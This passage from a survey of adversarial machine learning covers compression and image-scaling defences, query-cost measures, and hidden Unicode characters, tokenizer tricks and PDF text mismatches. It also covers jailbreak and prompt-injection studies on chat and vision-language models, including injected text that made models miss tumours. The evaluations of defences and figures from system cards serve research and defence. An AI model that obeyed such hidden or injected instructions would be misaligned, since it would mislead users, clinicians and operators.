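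### Why compression seemed to help

Developers had proposed compression and rounding as defences because they erase small changes, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken such defences with white-box attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Compression might still have protected a system that showed attackers only labels. A test with an unmodified attack would have supported this, since JPEG compression raises the perturbation in the table from 3.6 to 9.2.

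The attack that allowed for compression needed only 1.5, less than half what it needed with no compression, probably because rounding can magnify changes as well as erase them. Rounding colours to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, which are 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel's value lies just below a rounding threshold, raising it by one step changes what the model receives by 17. JPEG compression also rounds, after converting blocks of pixels into patterns of different frequencies. An attacker who knows where the thresholds lie can choose small changes that rounding will magnify.

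Random preprocessing did better against attackers who rely on queries. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which adding a little random noise to each input hindered all the decision-based attacks of the time. Near the decision boundary, noise makes the model's answers inconsistent, and those answers are the attacker's only information. Brendel and colleagues, however, had expected decision-based attacks to cope well with randomness. White-box attackers lose much less because they can average over the noise on their own computers.

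Designing an attack to account for preprocessing can also make it easier to notice. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) judged black-box attacks by whether their images survived compression, escaped automatic detection and looked normal to people. They found that existing methods tended to do well on one of these criteria by doing worse on the others, and proposed a method that balances them better.

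### Scaling defences and small perturbations

Defences against image-scaling attacks had seemed much stronger than compression when their designers tested them against attackers who hid a whole picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead used resizing to hide a small perturbation, so that the attack exploited t and f together. They tested it against the median and random filters of Quiring and colleagues and the three detection tests in Decamouflage. Only the random filter prevented the attacker from gaining an advantage from resizing.

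The median filter works well as a defence when the hidden picture differs greatly from the visible one. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have the values 96 to 104, with a median of 100. An attacker must change five of them by about 100 steps each to raise the median to 200, but can raise it to 101 by changing one pixel by one step. A hidden picture requires large shifts in the median all over the image, while an adversarial perturbation requires only small ones.

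The detectors failed for a related reason. They checked for a second picture or for the regular grid of strongly altered pixels that such a picture leaves, and a small perturbation produced neither clearly enough. The random filter held up because it replaces each important pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, so on average every pixel in the window counts equally and the attacker has no small set of influential pixels to exploit.

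Gao and colleagues measured the advantage of exploiting the resizing. They used 672 × 672 photographs, a ResNet-50 that takes 224 × 224 inputs, and 10,000 queries per photograph. Without a defence, HopSkipJump succeeded within a fixed perturbation limit on 36% of the photographs when it ignored the resizing and 74% when it exploited the resizing. The median filter roughly halved these rates, to 19% and 39%. The adapted attack still did slightly better against the filtered system than the ordinary attack did against the model alone (33%).

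They also tested Tencent's commercial image-analysis service on 100 pictures, with 3,000 queries per picture. The attack that exploited resizing succeeded on 51.7% of them and the ordinary attack on 21.8%, using a looser limit. The queries cost $1.18 per picture.

### What a query costs

An operator can also monitor queries. A decision-based attack sends thousands of slight variations on one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two defences that check sequences of queries for signs of such an attack, one published by Steven Chen and colleagues in 2020 and the other, Blacklight, from 2022. An attacker may try to avoid detection by spreading queries over several accounts. Monitoring can't detect an attacker who relies on transfer and sends only the finished picture, but that picture is less likely to work.

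Many services already have a simpler safeguard, which is to suspend users who keep uploading forbidden material. Researchers had usually compared attacks by their total number of queries, as if all queries cost the same. Debenedetti and colleagues instead counted flagged queries separately, meaning those that the model classifies as forbidden:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. Existing attacks did badly by this measure. In a test on ImageNet that treated the original label as forbidden, HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries, of which 54% would have been flagged, and the Boundary Attack made 4,555, of which 84% would have been flagged. High shares are hard to avoid because an attacker who explores a boundary from both sides crosses it constantly.

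The researchers reduced the number of flagged queries with an idea from a puzzle in which someone with a single egg must find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking. The safe solution is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Their attacks likewise approach the boundary from the permitted side, although this takes more queries in total.

They tried this on a commercial detector of nudity and sexual content, using 200 ordinary ImageNet pictures that another such detector had classified as unsuitable. The original attack, RayS, made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. If c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 1,000, the weighted total falls from 172,225 to 79,311. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255 and were noticeable.

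The researchers estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged upload costs the user 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, so a ratio of 1,000 is plausible for social media. For attacks that minimize ‖δ‖₂, however, even this ratio may not be enough to justify the extra queries. The best new version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5–1.8 compared with HopSkipJump, and it made 350–1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that these cost money too. The additional queries would also give a system that looks for near-duplicates many more to find.

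### What real attackers do

These costs may explain why researchers have found so few such attacks outside the laboratory. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial machine learning low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

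They also did the phishing-page detector study that Vassilev and colleagues cite. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The attackers' tricks that the researchers identified in the rest had been known for decades.

Attackers also get less information from real systems than from laboratory models. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so an attacker can't easily tell which input caused which decision.

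Human skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted its solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so an attack that uses few queries may still take a lot of human work.

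Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, drew a practical conclusion from this in 2025. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, then robustness pays only when

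A · p > z

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 percentage points, so by this formula it would be worthwhile only if more than 8% of all inputs were attacks, even before counting the extra cost of training. The result changes if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, which Raff and colleagues accept is common in fraud. They recommend cheaper measures first, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, checking random predictions by hand and retraining the model regularly. They still consider black-box evasion a realistic threat, but think white-box attacks are usually impractical unless the attacker has stolen the model or can extract it from software on their own computer.

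The evidence that attackers don't use gradients has gaps. Incident databases omit attacks that nobody notices. The phishing samples were ones the detector was uncertain about, so the study could not find pages that had fooled the detector completely. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it relies on the same researchers rather than new incidents.

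*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counterexample, an attack on Gmail. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to help identify an attachment's file type and choose the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika publicly and used the same parameters in Gmail, so anyone could attack it as a white box. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify its type in 90% of cases. Gmail could then send the file to a scanner built for a different type, so the attacker did not have to evade the right one. With Gmail's permission, the researchers confirmed that such a file could get through the entire system.

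In this case, computing gradients was easier than disguising malware in the usual ways. Google has since deployed a more resistant version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues agree that very few criminals are known to have used gradients. Their result concerns what attackers could gain by doing so, which is much easier to achieve when the model running in production has also been released.

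In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described malware whose author had tried to fool AI systems with a plain sentence, without any optimization. The sentence told any AI model examining the file to ignore its previous instructions. The models Check Point tested did not follow this instruction, and the file looked like an unfinished experiment.

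## Hidden characters, token boundaries and document text, 2021–2026

In an image-scaling attack, a person and a model receive different pictures from the same file, and the same can happen with text. A person reads shapes on a screen, while a language model receives the character codes behind them, and different codes can produce identical shapes. In a PDF, the page a person reads can differ by whole sentences from the text that software extracts for the model.

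### Same letters, different codes

Computers store each character as a number. Unicode, the standard that most software uses, covered 143,859 characters in 2021. It gives letters from different alphabets separate numbers even when they look alike, as with the Latin letter x and the Cyrillic letter х:

| On screen | Character codes |
|---|---|
| box | 98, 111, 120 |
| boх | 98, 111, 1093 |

In most fonts a reader can't tell these words apart, but a program that compares them finds that they differ.

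Scammers were using such tricks long before language models. In July 2000 someone imitated PayPal's web address with a capital I in place of the final l. In 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing emails that used invisible characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's filters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) brought the method to adversarial machine learning and identified 24 characters with no width. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, then tested a wider set of four changes:

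| Change | What the text contains | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Extra characters with no width | The original text |
| Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) | A letter from another alphabet | The same letter, or nearly so |
| Reordering | Characters in one order, with codes that display them in another | The original order |
| Deletion | Extra characters, with codes that erase them from the display | The original text |

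Most of these features have ordinary uses. Direction codes, for example, help an Arabic newspaper quote an English phrase, because Arabic runs from right to left. But a model usually processes the stored order, not the displayed one. In one test, a sentence displayed account number 1234 but stored the digits as 4321, and the French translation gave 4321.

Unlike word substitutions, which a careful reader may notice, hidden characters disrupt the model's input without changing the visible wording. Many models of the time replaced any character they did not know with a single "unknown" token, and an invisible character inside a word could break it into unfamiliar pieces.

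Boucher and colleagues needed only the models' outputs to design their attacks. Their program began with 32 random sets of changes to a sentence, combined the most damaging ones and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They tested eight systems on five tasks. Three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is. The other five were open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face.

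A single change considerably worsened the output of vulnerable models, and three made most of them useless. IBM's toxicity classifier lost up to 75% of its performance. In a targeted attack on a Facebook model that classifies how two sentences are related, five changes produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% expected without an attack. The rate was 79.6% when the attacker could see only the model's answer and not its probabilities. Sentences altered to degrade Google's translations also degraded Microsoft's, and vice versa.

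Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models, probably because their tokenizers discarded them. The commercial tests were small, with 20 sentences for each translation service and 50 for Perspective. Most current language models can represent any character as a series of bytes, so they no longer need an "unknown" token. An unusual character still produces a different sequence from the one a reader would expect.

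Search engines were also vulnerable. In 2021 a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but none after the researchers added 250 invisible characters to the query. A follow-up, *Boosting Big Brother*, demonstrated similar attacks on Google and Bing.

The altered text also has to reach the model intact. Most programs do not copy deleted characters to the clipboard, so the attacker generally has to submit the text directly in a deletion attack. In a text-message test, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters survived transmission, but the messaging app corrupted the reordering code. A character that is invisible in one program may also be visible in another. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal,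 a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 left no visible trace in any of the three.

### Instructions in invisible characters

Invisible characters can also encode a message. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes how some instructors use this to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot. The assignment looks normal, but the copied text contains a hidden request that makes the chatbot include a recognizable mark in its answer.

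*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow such messages. Graves hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer in each of 30 trivia questions, using two invisible encodings. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 answers. Without tools or a hint that a message was present, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run programs, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. When the prompt also explained how to decode the message, the rate reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

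The models' ability to run programs mattered because decoding the characters is laborious for a language model but trivial for a short program. The highest rates came when the models were told how to decode the characters. An attacker who controls only a web page or document usually can't add that explanation to the operator's prompt, so the low rates are more relevant to that attacker. How well each code worked also depended on the model. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in one code and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed every message in the second code.

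### One word, nine splittings

Language models process tokens instead of letters, so a model can receive the same text as different token sequences even when every character is ordinary. Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, a developer starts with single bytes or characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. The developer repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so it always produces the same tokens for a given text.

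The vocabulary usually allows other splittings as well. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of a vocabulary that contains all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokenizer would turn "revolution" into one token, but these are also valid:

- re + v + ol + ution
- r + e + v + o + l + u + t + i + o + n

Each of the three shorter pieces can stay whole or be split into letters, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 splittings. Keeping the whole word as a single token adds a ninth. Ten such words in a row have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, splittings. Developers train models almost entirely on the standard splitting, so nearly all the others are new to the model.

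Unusual token splits affect ordinary tasks less than one might expect. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama-3.1 normally groups the digits of a number from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised its accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

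Zheng and colleagues traced this tolerance to the training that turns a text-predicting model into a chat model. Both kinds of model captured the meaning of the unusually split text but processed it as if it contained misspellings. The text-predicting models continued in the same style and produced nonsense, while the chat models answered normally.

Changing how text is split into tokens did more harm when the model was small or an attacker chose the splits. Steger and colleagues found that splitting text into tokens at random reduced the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8% on tasks such as counting letters. Training the model on varied splits removed most of this weakness without lowering its accuracy on normal text. They also cite a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues, who found that searching through alternative splits could get around a model's safety training without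 changing a letter of the request.

That attack requires control over the tokens themselves. Someone who runs an open model has this control, but most commercial services take text through a web form or an API, as SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025) points out, and split it with their own tokenizer.

An outside attacker can still alter text to change how it is split into tokens. Many operators place a small classifier in front of a language model to block spam, abuse or prompt injection, and the two may split the same text differently. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) found that slight spelling changes could make a classifier miss text that the model behind it, or a human recipient, still understood. Classifiers that used byte-pair encoding or the similar WordPiece method were vulnerable, but those that used Unigram, which chooses the most probable split of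 the whole text, were not. The model family usually determines the tokenizer, so an operator can often tell in advance whether a classifier is at risk.

### A page and its extracted text

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page, and may separately specify which letters the drawn shapes represent. Software uses this information to extract text for searching, copying and screen readers. The PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the drawn page. When a user uploads a PDF to an AI service, the model often receives the extracted text, which the user never sees.

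*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways in which the text a model receives from a file can differ from the text a user sees, and groups them into four families. A file can declare different text from the letters it shows, contain text that the page does not show, or store visible words out of reading order. It can also have incomplete font information, which different programs fill in differently. Only the second family involves hidden text, so a filter that looks for hidden text will miss the others. A program can extract words in the wrong order even from a file that nobody has manipulated. If a table has the rows A B, C D and E F, a program that reads down one column at a time extracts A C E B D F.

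Each of the 16 PDF tools the researchers tested was affected by 9 to 22 of the 25 differences. They then used these differences to add false but harmless claims to short documents, and asked seven commercial AI services to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. Depending on the service, 12 to 21 of the differences led the model, at least once in ten attempts, to repeat a claim that was not on the page. Most of these worked at least eight times. When the researchers removed the differences and kept the visible text, none of 1,260 runs produced the false claims.

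The results depended mainly on the software that prepared the document. The same 15 differences affected three Anthropic models of different sizes. For GPT-5.4, 21 differences affected the model through OpenAI's API, but 17 affected nominally the same model through Microsoft's cloud. Running a model on one's own computer did not help much, since two popular desktop programs passed on the altered text for 16 and 17 of the differences.

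### The sixth problem

In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge. The printed pages looked the same, but the extractable text of the second version contained a sixth problem: solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. He gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

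Neither assistant added a sixth answer when given the ordinary quiz. When given the altered one, both solved the hidden problem correctly (t = 3 or t = 8) and noted that it was not on the visible page. The hidden text also included other requests, such as repeating a phrase from *The Shining*, which neither assistant visibly carried out.

The experiment produced only four answer sheets, one for each combination of assistant and version, so it can't show how often this happens. Howard also did not know how either assistant processed the PDF. He regards the sixth answer as a failure because hidden text added to the task the user had set. But the user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and both assistants disclosed where the extra problem came from, so a teacher could investigate. The outcome would have been more worrying if the assistants had said nothing, or if the hidden text had changed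 one of the visible questions. Why models follow instructions in their data is a separate problem from how those instructions stay hidden from the user.

### Cleaning up characters

The most familiar defence is Unicode normalization, which converts equivalent forms of a character into one. The letter é, for example, can be a single character (code point 233) or an e followed by a combining accent (code points 101 and 769), and normalization makes the two match. But it does not turn a Cyrillic х into a Latin x, because they are different letters, and it leaves zero-width characters in place. A stronger form also replaces stylized characters with plain ones, which can change the meaning, as when 2⁵ becomes 25.

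An operator can go further and delete all invisible characters. Boucher and colleagues suggest this for applications that don't need them, but many people rely on these characters. Persian writers use one to keep certain letters within a word from joining, so deleting it produces misspellings. Graves warns that indiscriminate deletion would also damage Indic scripts and emoji, where an invisible joiner combines several characters into one symbol. Even the rarely used characters in one of his two codes are needed for the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. He recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages produce instead of banning whole groups of characters.

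Look-alike letters are harder to handle. An operator could convert each one to its most common counterpart, but in Russian text this would turn "сор", which means "litter", into the English "cop". Flagging only words that mix alphabets would avoid this problem but miss a word made entirely of look-alikes. Direction codes have a better solution, because software can rearrange the stored text into the order shown on screen, which preserves mixed Arabic and English text. Deletion codes have few legitimate uses in a model's input, so a program can apply them or warn the user.

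### Reading the visible page

Another approach is to render the text as an image and use optical character recognition (OCR) to read it back, so that the model receives what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on the altered sentences they had made for Facebook's translation model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the translation score for unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes. The drop would probably be larger for languages that OCR reads poorly.

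*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) compared how tools handle white and tiny text in PDFs, which some authors had reportedly used to influence AI reviews of their papers. Tools that read the file's text passed the hidden words on, while OCR of the page image did not pick them up. However, *Invisible Threats* (2023) showed that someone who tampers with an OCR model during training can make it add invisible characters to its output.

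This method is also slow. Drawing and reading a PDF took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds on average, and providers may be tempted to skip it for long files. Gemini 3's web chat resisted all 25 differences in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but was affected by 21 of them when the altered page came at the end of a 120-page document. The service had apparently switched to extracted text without telling the user. Discarding the file's own text can also make documents less accessible to blind readers and others who rely on AI tools to describe them, because that text can include image descriptions that aren't visible on the page.

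### Comparing the two versions

An operator can look for hidden text by checking whether a document's extracted text matches its visible text. The detector *PhantomLint* (2025) does this for PDFs and web pages by comparing each block of extracted text with OCR of the same area. However, many legitimate documents fail this check. A scanned book, for instance, often has an invisible layer of text behind each page image to make it searchable.

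Liu and Ming instead wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 differences and takes under 0.3 seconds per file. They ran it on 4,722 academic papers and 5,000 PDFs from the web, treating both sets as harmless. It found signs of hidden or substituted text in fewer than 0.5% of files in either set, but flagged 6.81% of the academic papers, about 320, for font problems. The researchers examined 30 of these and found no attacks. Most came from TeX, typesetting software that many mathematicians and scientists use, which often omits the information that links shapes to letters. Blocking every flagged file would turn away many ordinary scientific papers, so Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner only to choose which files to check more closely.

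## Adversarial inputs reach chat models, 2023–2026

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label, which a program can check. A chat model writes free-form text, and thousands of answers may suit an attacker equally well. When researchers began attacking chat models in 2023, they therefore had to define success before they could measure it. They also found that small changes to an image, which they had known for ten years could fool classifiers, could control the text that a chat model produced.

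### Judging an answer

An attacker may want a chat model to produce a chosen sentence, break one of its developer's rules or take an unwanted action, such as forwarding private email. A judge has to decide whether this happened, and the judge can be a program, a person or another model. Let x′ be the attacker's input, and let J(y) be 1 if the judge counts the answer y as a success and 0 if not. The attack succeeds if

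J(f(t(x′))) = 1

Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers report either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds.

A program can easily check whether a model produced a chosen sentence, and often whether it took a chosen action, such as forwarding an email. Broken rules are harder to recognize. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as toxic if it contained a particular toxic word or phrase. In one case the model produced the insult, then said it was joking and was programmed to be polite. The program counted this as a success, though a person might not. The researchers found fewer than ten such doubtful cases in the answers they inspected.

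Later studies often used language models as judges, which can consider the whole answer but also make mistakes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals, an apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A single judge would accept 10% of failed attacks, while the panel would accept only about 0.05% of them but reject about 8% of successful ones. Real judge models tend to share weaknesses, so a panel helps less than this calculation suggests.

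The attacker's identity also affects what counts as a valid attack. Users who want to jailbreak a model have no one to deceive, so they have no reason to keep a perturbation small or make their text look natural. A third party who plants content in someone else's email or documents may have to keep it inconspicuous.

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

Developers train chat models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and they call this training alignment. Carlini and colleagues tested whether it withstands inputs optimized to defeat it. They ran two automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three open models. The attacker knew all the parameters and could choose 30 tokens in the user's message, placed before or after an ordinary question. The chat software then added its own marker to start the model's turn, so the attacker did not control the words right before the output.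 Earlier attacks had usually controlled those words, which is easier.

ARCA, the stronger attack, had these success rates:

| Model | Training | Tokens before the question | Tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Neither chat nor alignment | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | Chat only | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Chat and alignment | 6% | 8% |

GBDA never exceeded 16%. These figures could mean that Vicuna's alignment training offers good protection, or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have worked. The researchers therefore tested the attacks on problems that they knew had a solution.

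GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but the right preceding text can make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers looked for such texts by brute force, choosing target tokens with a probability of only about one in a million and trying up to a million sequences for each problem. They then gave the same problems to two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which solved 11.1% and 3.1% of them, respectively. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the attacks solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

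The target tokens in this test were harmless, and GPT-2 should be easier to attack than an aligned model. An attack that misses most of the known solutions on GPT-2 is therefore a poor test of whether Vicuna has any. Weak tests had misled researchers about image classifiers in the same way, by making defences that hid the gradient seem to work.

### Pixels and tokens

Carlini and colleagues then attacked three open vision-language systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, by changing an image instead of the text. They used projected gradient descent, as Mądry and colleagues had against classifiers, and computed the gradient from the model's output back to the pixels. They targeted only the first few words of the answer, because a model that began a harmful answer tended to continue it. The attack succeeded every time, whatever question accompanied the image.

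The average perturbation length, ‖δ‖₂, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 × 224, each value typically changes by about 0.6 to 2.6 steps out of 255. The researchers describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but these lengths differ by a factor of less than five.

Images were easier to attack because an attacker can change pixel values in tiny steps and follow the gradient, as in attacks on classifiers. Text can only change by whole tokens, so the attacker can't move partway toward a replacement to see whether it helps, and the gradient gives only a rough ranking of replacements, as in HotFlip. Trying every combination is impossible for all but the shortest texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁴¹ ways to fill 30 positions.

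Images also give the attacker more control over what the language model receives. Each text token enters the model as a vector from a fixed list, but the vision encoder and connector can produce vectors that aren't on that list. Even a small image produces many vectors, and an attacker can change them by adjusting the pixels.

These experiments strongly favoured the attacker, who had the models' parameters, started from images of random noise instead of photographs, and faced no limit on the size of the perturbation. The models were small, and their harmful output consisted of insults and poor advice. But the results showed that alignment training had not removed the harmful behaviour, since some inputs could still bring it out. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect. Automated searches later found such text, some of which transferred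 to commercial models.

### Instructions that a person can read

An attacker can also write an instruction in the image. This works because the model can read, as with the paper label that misled CLIP, and because the model treats what it reads as a request. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients, many queries or a surrogate, one of which is required to compute an optimized perturbation. Such perturbations are meaningless to people, and whether they transfer to closed multimodal models is disputed. A written instruction should survive resizing and compression as long as the letters remain legible.

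An attacker who puts instructions in an image risks people reading them too. People may miss small or faint type, and in some image-scaling attacks the text appears only after the software has shrunk the image.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured how written instructions affect the way models read medical images. They collected one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancers: three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images and microscope slides. They asked four commercial models to describe each image using a fixed template.

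The injected instruction told the model to describe the organ but report that it looked healthy. The researchers put it in the user's message, in the image itself or in another image sent just before. Instructions in images were large and clear, dark grey on black, or very small. The researchers carried out 594 attacks in total.

A physician judged every answer. If a model wrote that it had ignored the tumour as instructed, the physician counted the answer as harmless, since it would alert the reader. The models also missed tumours when nobody attacked them, so the researchers defined the attack's success rate as the increase in missed tumours:

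| Model | Tumours missed without an injection | Tumours missed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text was about as harmful as large text for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours with clear text and 14% with faint text, which is below its miss rate without any attack. It may have been unable to read the faint text, in which case a model that could read it would have been easier to mislead.

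Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter an image before it reaches the hospital, for example at an outside radiology practice, or use a malicious browser extension to change what a doctor sends. The second route is particularly hard for a model to resist because, if the extension adds a sentence to the doctor's message, the model has no obvious way to tell who wrote that sentence.

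The study is small, and because every image contained a tumour, it can't show whether such instructions also cause false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on 100 video clips, using eight tasks such as finding a surgical sponge or judging a surgeon's skill. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80% of the time. Misleading text shown briefly at the start or end of a clip lowered this to 71–73%, and text shown throughout lowered it to 50%. With text shown throughout, the other three models fell from 65–74% to 16–24%.

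In a separate test on bleeding, the text made a false statement instead of giving an instruction. All four models missed more real bleeding when the text stated that there was none. When it stated that there was bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. A filter that looks for commands could easily miss such a statement, because the statement resembles text that operating-room equipment might display.

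### New attacks on old defences

Developers defend chat models by training them against attacks, filtering their input, giving them more time to reason and limiting what they may do. Each method can look much stronger than it is if it is tested only against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

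In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5.1. It covers tests of the model as an agent, which can use tools such as a browser or a code editor. The security company Gray Swan tested it with 1,804 prompt injections from public competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. Fable 5.1 followed 0.1% of them on the first attempt, and the chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 1.0%.

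Gray Swan also used Shade, an automated attacker that improves with training. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning turned on:

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
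| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 seemed to resist nearly all attacks until Gray Swan trained its attacker, Shade, for longer and on more varied examples. Both versions of Shade had practised on the same 40 tasks, an advantage that real attackers seldom have, so its success rates are higher than one would expect in practice. But Gray Swan had trained the earlier version against older Claude models and did not adapt it to the new ones, so an attacker who could practise on the latest model might have done better.

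The results for Fable 5.1 also depended on a filter against misuse. When the filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is more vulnerable to prompt injection. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier cases.

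The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt in tests published in February 2026. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be almost certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The attempts were evidently not independent, and on some tasks all 200 failed. In a coding environment, every attack on the same model failed, so a single figure for a model's resistance can be very misleading.

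Comparisons between companies are even less certain. Anthropic reports that the competition attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-performing model from another developer, and 24–53% of the time against most others. The other developers' models may have had different safeguards switched on. The test also changes. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 when that model came out, but the September figure was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios.

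### Training, filters and reasoning

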